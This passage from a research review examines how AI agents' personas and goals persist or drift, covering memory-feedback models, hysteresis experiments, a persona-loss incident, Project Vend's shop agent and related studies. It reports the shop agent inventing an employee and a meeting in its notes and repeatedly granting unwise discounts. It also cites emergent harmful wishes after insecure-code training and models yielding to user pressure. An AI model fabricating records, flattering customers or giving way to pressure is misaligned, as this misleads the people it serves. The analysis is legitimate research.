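Occasional summaries can reverse the outcome. If β is 1.2 and a summary halves the recorded trait every 50 sessions, the deviation grows by 22% between summaries and then halves, so neutrality becomes stable. If β is 0.9, the trait shrinks by 10% between summaries, but a summary that exaggerates it by 15% every 50 sessions more than makes up for the loss, so the trait grows.

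### Measuring the feedback

To apply the equation to a real agent, researchers would need to score the trait in the file and in behaviour on the same scale. They could then write traits of different strengths into copies of the file, prevent the agent from changing them, and measure how its behaviour responds. β is the slope of that response near neutrality. To estimate ε, they could have the agent behave in a known way for one session and measure how much the file's score changes. They could then use β and ε to predict a time constant before starting a long run, as e₀, s₀ and Km are used for an enzyme.

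Existing measurements cover only parts of this loop. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness in the memories of agents running on eight models, then gave the agents tasks to which these traits did not apply. The agents chose worse settings for their tool calls at a rate of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. Stored traits can therefore affect behaviour strongly, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the resulting behaviour the agents would write back to the memory file. Feedback could still be weak if they seldom record what they did.

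Random variation in behaviour also makes the stored trait vary. If behaviour in each session has a standard deviation of 0.5 around tanh(βm), the trait has a standard deviation of about 0.07 for β = 0.5 and 0.16 for β = 0.9. To account for such variation, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes running the same model with the same files in independent sessions, and counting a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between those runs. It also proposes keeping the files while changing the model. If behaviour then changes to match the new model rather than the files, the persona depends mainly on the weights, and m is the wrong slow variable.

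### Restoring an old self-description

Tallam tested whether memory preserves behaviour after someone restores the identity document. The agent, which used GPT-4.1 mini, began with a description that emphasised careful reasoning. Tallam replaced it with one that emphasised quick decisions, and the agent built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories. A judge model scored the agent's decisiveness on five tasks, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information. The average was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 for the edited agent with memories and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

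(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Tallam calls this number the hysteresis ratio. The experiment has no control agent that kept the careful description throughout while meeting the same users. Those users' preferences alone might have made such an agent just as decisive. The ratio was also measured at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the remaining change would fade.

A pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which used embeddings instead of a judge, produced ratios of 0.78 and 0.80. The "memory" was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the general effect of adding text to the context. The pilot could not have detected hysteresis, because the list did not depend on the agent's description. The restored agent therefore received exactly the same input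 as a never-edited agent with that list.

### An identity document that went unread

A persona can also disappear while its file stays unchanged. In February 2026, Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as someone else and denied that it could message its user. This happened after a series of automated "heartbeat" messages, which prompt an agent to check whether it has anything to do. David Fraile Navarro, who investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona.

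The cause was a fault in the surrounding software. It put the persona into the system prompt on the first turn of a session but left it out on every later turn, although the conversation remained. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions when Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, and in none of 20 when the software supplied the persona on every turn. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, as did all ten with 15, so the failures did not build up over successive heartbeats. Restoring the persona text made the agent speak as Paul again on the next turn in five out of five conversations.

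This is strong evidence against slow drift in Paul's case. The persona file, which is the slow variable, never changed. Paul's behaviour changed at once because the model had stopped receiving the file, and it reverted as soon as the model received the file again.

The conversation could still maintain the persona for a while. Without the persona text, the agent kept its identity on the next turn in all 20 sessions after a substantial exchange with a human, but visibly lost it in eight of ten sessions after a single heartbeat. A ghost attractor could also keep the agent in its persona briefly. To look for one, researchers would have to continue the human conversation without the persona text and count how many turns the Paul persona lasted over many runs.

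They would also need to measure more than tone. In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, the agent resumed ordinary conversation after the user contradicted it. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 such recovered agents who they were, only one answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that still had the persona text did. A score based on tone alone would have counted all 18 as recovered.

### "Identity as attractor"

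Some developers hope that an identity document not only instructs a model but also puts its activations in a stable region. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) compared one agent's identity document and seven paraphrases of it with documents for seven other agents, including a legal adviser and a fitness coach. Vasilenko ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B once and averaged the activations over all the document's tokens. In layer 24 of 32, the average cosine distance was 0.0070 among the original and its paraphrases, and 0.0221 between them and the other agents' documents. The separation remained when the other documents had the same headings and commands as the original, so the format doesn't explain it.

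But similar inputs would give similar activations in almost any model, because every continuous function maps sufficiently close inputs to close outputs, whether or not applying it repeatedly leads to an attractor. Vasilenko acknowledges that the claim is about geometry, not dynamics, and that paraphrases of a financial analyst's document also form a cluster. The paraphrases do move closer together between layers 8 and 24, but layers are stages in processing one text, whereas persistence is about what happens over many turns or sessions.

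Two further results count against reading the cluster as a basin that holds an agent. At the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one, paraphrases were no closer to each other than to other agents' documents. When Vasilenko added a scientific text about the agent after its identity document, the distance from the centre of the cluster rose from 0.006 to 0.083, about twelve times the typical distance between two paraphrases. An agent's context also fills with other text in ordinary use, so this average would leave the cluster.

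A text's closeness to the cluster also needs to be compared with that of an unrelated text. The scientific text alone covered 65% of the distance from a neutral prompt to the full identity document, but a paper on protein folding covered 55%, so most of that 65% had nothing to do with the agent's identity.

To test for an attractor, researchers could start copies of an agent with differently altered identity documents, let each copy revise its own document for many sessions, and see whether the versions converge. They would have to withhold the original document, because an agent with access to it could copy it back even if there were no attractor.

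### Shops and radio stations

In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. On the afternoon of 31 March, it described a conversation about restocking with an employee who did not exist. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. After employees objected, Claudius identified the date as April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff said that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. It then went back to running the shop normally.

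The episode began and ended suddenly and lasted less than two days, which fits the description of a metastable state. However, a single episode can't show how the durations of such episodes are distributed, and the date gave Claudius an outside cue to leave the state. The note about the invented meeting may also have stabilised the recovery, because Claudius could later read it as an explanation. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how it ended. Deleting the note from a copy of the agent would have shown whether the recovery depended on it.

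Claudius's discounts lasted much longer. When an employee pointed out that nearly all customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it offered them again within days. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, with new tools and instructions. The business did better, but the eagerness to please remained. After Anthropic added a second agent as manager, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

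The tendency survived a change of model and reappeared in refunds, so it probably doesn't come mainly from the notes. Anthropic suspects that it comes from training models to be helpful, and so lies in the weights. If so, none of the three readings is needed to explain why it persists. Customers also kept asking for favours. Better prompts eventually reduced the unwise discounts, but by then the staff had begun to tire of asking for them.

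Although they had a business to run, the two agents also sometimes wrote to each other all night, ending in messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic compares this with the "spiritual bliss" conversations. Stronger instructions eventually stopped these exchanges.

A newer shop agent, Luna, manages Andon Market in San Francisco, which opened in April 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). By August, Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and that someone had to remind it. If repeated summaries had weakened the policy's wording, this would be drift in a slow variable. If the policy was still in storage but Luna had not loaded it, the case would resemble Paul's. Earlier versions of the memory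 files would show which happened.

Andon Labs, the company behind Luna, also let Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each run a radio station for six months. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that all four began with the same prompt and 20 dollars but developed entirely different personalities. Feedback through memory could have amplified small early differences, as in the equation with β = 1.2, but the models may simply have had different defaults from the start. Running several stations per model would help to separate these explanations. If defaults were responsible, stations run by the same model should sound alike, whereas strong feedback could make even those stations sound different.

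## Other explanations of persistence and how to test between them

If the radio stations' personalities differed only because their models had different defaults, no slow variable kept them apart. A goal or persona could also persist because the model rereads its instructions at every step, or because the conversation keeps giving it evidence that the same character is speaking. Each of these explanations fits many of the results so far, and slow-manifold theory is useful only if it predicts something they do not.

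### Rereading the goal

A transformer can follow an instruction a thousand steps after receiving it without keeping the instruction active in between, because attention can retrieve the text when it becomes relevant. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) contrasts this with fading memory, in which a changing state integrates recent input and gradually loses the distant past. Attention retrieves earlier text by its content, and its reach is designed not to shrink with distance. On this account, a goal has no time constant of its own. It lasts until software removes its text, though it weakens when other text competes with it.

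The best causal evidence comes from conversations about bookings and searches. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) prevented eight models from attending to the words in which a user had stated a detail, such as a name or a time. The models then chose the right value in 20% to 24% of cases, compared with 47% to 61% without the block. Blocking other passages of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

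Dokme and Heck also used a linear classifier to look for the value in the models' activations. It identified the value in 96% to 99% of cases at the original mention, but in 18% to 31% three turns later, just before the model acted. Once the researchers supplied the name of the missing detail, the classifier succeeded in 62% to 94% of cases. The models apparently retrieve a value when they use it, although the activations already indicated which kinds of detail the user had specified. A goal could be an exact instruction that the model looks up, or part of a general summary that is present before every action.

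Old text also keeps some influence after an update. When a user had replaced one value with another, hiding the original mention still lowered the models' relative preference for the old value by an average of 6.3 units of log-probability, compared with 14.7 while that value was current. Competition between old and new text could therefore produce hysteresis like that in the reversal tests by Menon and colleagues, even if no internal state holds the old goal.

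### Inferring which character is speaking

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, argues that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of the evidence is that models trained to write insecure code can go on to express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. On this view, writing insecure code is evidence of a malicious character if nobody asked for it, but only of an obedient one if somebody did.

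Within a conversation, messages and replies could count as evidence in the same way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into an equation. If p is the probability that the model assigns to a persona, the log-odds of the persona are ln(p/(1 − p)), and

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the persona's starting value after training, N is the number of examples of its behaviour in the context, and m is the strength of a steering vector that the researchers added to the activations. They estimated b, γ, α and a from the model's behaviour. When α is above zero, each example adds less than the one before.

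Bigelow and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers from personas such as a narcissist or a psychopath, then measured how likely the next answer was to be in character. The probability hardly changed at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. Steering the model towards the persona made the rise come earlier, and steering away made it come later. They fitted an equation to these probabilities, and its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the measured values at r = 0.98. The equation also predicted how many examples would make the persona more probable than not (r = 0.97).

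Many S-shaped curves would fit a single rise, so the successful predictions across steering strengths provide stronger support than that fit. But all the examples favoured the same persona, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the evidence stops or reverses.

Strong evidence may change a model's persona within a single message. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured how well a model predicted text written in a character's voice. The model assigned the opening tokens much lower probabilities without a prompt naming the role than with one, but most of the difference disappeared over several dozen tokens. The paper interprets this as a shift away from the Assistant, although the model may only have been picking up the text's vocabulary.

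### A plateau without a ghost

Inference about which character is speaking can produce the same pattern as a ghost attractor, a plateau followed by a one-way exit. Suppose that the log-odds of the default character start at 4 and that each message subtracts 0.5. The probability that the default character is speaking is then 98% at the start, 88% after four messages, 50% after eight and 12% after twelve. The log-odds fall at a constant rate throughout, but the probability plateaus at first because a change in log-odds has little effect on a probability close to 1. The first message lowers the probability by about 1 percentage point, and the eighth lowers it by 12.

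Inference can also produce stay lengths that look like those of a ghost. If the effect of each message varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the log-odds take about eight messages to reach zero, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 messages. Noise-driven hopping with the same mean would have a standard deviation of about eight messages. A histogram of stay lengths can therefore distinguish inference from hopping, but not from a ghost.

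Neutral messages would provide a better test. If the pressure stops after four messages and the later ones are uninformative, the probability under inference stays at 88% indefinitely. A persona near a ghost would keep moving, either on to the exit or, if the pressure had removed the attractor, back to where it started.

Researchers could also reverse the order of the messages. If each message counts as independent evidence, four that subtract 0.5 from the log-odds and four that add 0.5 bring it back to 4 in either order. In the carry-over equation used earlier for personas, recent messages count for more. With a carry-over of 0.8 and a neutral start, the same eight messages produce a final value 0.87 above neutral if the positive ones come last and 0.87 below it if they come first.

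### Dispositions in the weights

A model that is helpful in every conversation doesn't need to carry its helpfulness from one message to the next, because the same weights produce every reply. This explanation accounts best for what models drift towards, such as the persona-free behaviour they return to in *Persistent Personas?*. In one experiment in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, ten agents that had lost Paul's persona text received a greeting that didn't mention Paul. None seemed confused about its identity, but when asked directly, all ten said they were Claude.

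Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant Axis exists in models before assistant training, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. Training may therefore select a default from characters the model could already simulate. But a fixed default can't explain how the same weights sustain different personas in different conversations, or when a model leaves an assigned persona.

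Swapping models mid-task separates the effects of the weights from those of the history. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), one model took over tasks along with the record of another model's earlier sessions. When Qwen3.5-27B was given the history of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B in a shopping task, it mentioned budgets and verified its choices less often, at rates close to the smaller model's. Some habits transferred less strongly in web searches, where long documents fill the history and software condenses it.

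*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar exchange in a simulated community of 50 agents. An agent that kept its own persona prompt but received another agent's memory and conversation history behaved like the other agent. One of the two histories came from an agent that had fallen silent, and the agent that received it also became inactive. In both studies, history had more influence on the agent's behaviour than the weights or persona prompt that should have kept it constant.

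### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The table compares a slow internal state, which could be a slow manifold, a ghost or a well, with the three alternatives in their simplest forms.

| Experiment | Slow internal state | Rereading | Inference | Disposition in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last message, vary the history | replies differ, and the difference changes at the system's own rate | replies differ while the relevant text is in context | replies differ according to the evidence, whatever its order | replies are the same |
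| Delete the goal text, keep later turns | the goal outlasts its text for a time | the goal is lost at once unless later turns repeat it | the goal survives as far as later turns imply it | the trained default returns at once |
| Transplant or disturb a recurrent state | the recipient takes on the donor's goal, and unrelated disturbances fade faster | any effect ends when the agent reads its instructions again | the recipient takes on the donor's odds, which change only with new evidence | the recipient keeps its default |
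| Raise pressure, then lower it | an after-effect changes under neutral messages | the after-effect lasts while the pressure text remains | the after-effect lasts until opposing evidence arrives | there is no after-effect |

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) varied the history before a fixed request. Over ten rounds, six models talked with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex and who stood by the decision, wavered or came to regret it. The final request contradicted this history. An executive who had stood by the decision or wavered asked for an email offering Alex the job back, while one who had come to regret it asked for an announcement ruling out a return. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the requested text in 4 of 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Given the same requests without any history, the five models tested produced the text every time.

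The history must therefore have caused the refusals, which neither the weights nor the last message alone can explain. This limits how far we can generalise from the regression in *The Assistant Axis*, where the latest message predicted most of a persona's position. The weights still mattered, since the models reacted differently to similar histories. GPT-5.5 delivered the text, then always expressed a view based on the history when the executive asked for its opinion.

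Kimi's results don't fit the simplest version of the inference account. It complied in 8 of 15 runs after the executive had been consistent and in 4 of 15 after the executive had wavered, although wavering is weaker evidence that the executive wants to keep Alex out. The difference could be chance, or Kimi may have inferred something else, such as that the executive's decisions were unstable. Unless researchers specify in advance what a model infers and how much each message counts, the inference account can fit almost any result.

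The fault in Paul's software closely resembled the deletion experiment. Inference explains why the persona survived a substantial human exchange but usually not a heartbeat, since the exchange presumably contained more evidence of Paul. The weights explain why Claude replaced Paul. The model had to recompute its cache after the system prompt changed, as in the reversal tests, so the incident couldn't reveal a slow internal state.

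Researchers could look for such a state by deleting only the goal's own entries from the cache. The model computed the later entries while the goal was visible, so they may contain traces of it, which *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) calls notes. In that study, a model processed a long instruction in isolation, and the researchers inserted the resulting cache entries into another context. The model made the same decisions as when it had processed everything together, so it evidently did not need the instruction's notes on the earlier text while that text was still available. The deletion experiment would show whether notes are enough once the goal's own entries are gone.

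Recurrent models allow a more direct test because they carry their past in a state of fixed size. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited the states of Mamba models to replace one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil. Changing the state alone could make a model name the new concept. When the task required a further step, such as naming the language of a country, the edited models often gave the concept itself instead of the answer. Wang and Reid edited the state at every position in the prompt, so the results don't show how long a single change lasts. The concepts also were not goals or personas.

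*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) disturbed the state once, by adding random noise at step 20. The error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps in networks whose update depends nonlinearly on their state, but in Mamba models it shrank only through the general decay of the state. A Mamba component that preserves a goal for a thousand tokens would therefore preserve an error in it for just as long. To test for a stored goal, researchers could give two copies of a recurrent model opposite instructions, have both read the same long neutral text, and then swap their states.

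*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on two sets of 500 factual multiple-choice questions. A user insisted more and more strongly on a wrong answer, then asked the model to ignore those claims (the reset). For Mistral 7B on the harder set, the average probability of the wrong answer was 9% without pressure, 92% under pressure and still 75% after the reset. In approximate log-odds, the pressure added 4.7 and the reset removed only 1.3. For Qwen2.5 7B on the easier set, the pressure added 4.8 and the reset removed nearly all of it.

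Retractions, self-checks and requests to ignore the pressure restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Deleting the pressure messages restored it in all 14, which is unsurprising because the remaining conversation was practically clean. Partial deletion is more informative. In five combinations with large after-effects, the probability of the wrong answer averaged 0.46 above normal after the reset. The excess was 0.41 without the most insistent message, 0.28 without the two strongest, and 0.001 without any pressure messages.

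Rereading and inference would both produce this gradual decline. But an ideal reasoner would largely disregard a claim that its source had withdrawn, so the failure of retractions suggests that any inference was imperfect. The model's own earlier answers also remained in the context, and Shnaidman didn't separate their influence from the user's. The after-effect persisted despite a request to forget, but when Shnaidman added trusted evidence for the correct answer without deleting anything, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%.

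Personality instructions can leave a milder after-effect. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) switched the assigned personality of vision-language models mid-conversation. The new instruction mostly took effect, but models told to be low in openness scored 2.3 on a five-point scale after a switch, compared with 1.0 when given that instruction first. To find out whether a slow state causes such after-effects, researchers would need to continue the conversation with neutral messages and repeat the measurement several times.

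### Compatible descriptions

The explanations may describe the same system at different levels. Bigelow and colleagues cite the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between a system's behaviour, the algorithms that drive it and the mechanisms that carry them out. Inference could describe which conclusion a model reaches, and rereading could describe how it gets there from the evidence. The weights would supply the starting odds. The log-odds equation is compatible with all three explanations, since training sets b and the context supplies the N examples.

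Slow-manifold theory can also fit this picture. Without new evidence, the log-odds stay constant, as the stored eye position does on a perfect line attractor, while the topic and wording of the replies can change quickly. Someone who observed only the replies couldn't tell whether the model kept a running total of the evidence or recomputed it from the text each time.

The single-reply version of Beckmann and Butlin's cache edit, suggested earlier, could also show which of those two descriptions is closer to what the model does. If the model keeps a running total, changing the total stored at one reply should shift all later replies by the same amount in log-odds. If it adds up the evidence again for each reply, the change should affect only the edited reply's contribution, and other evidence in the context could still outweigh it.
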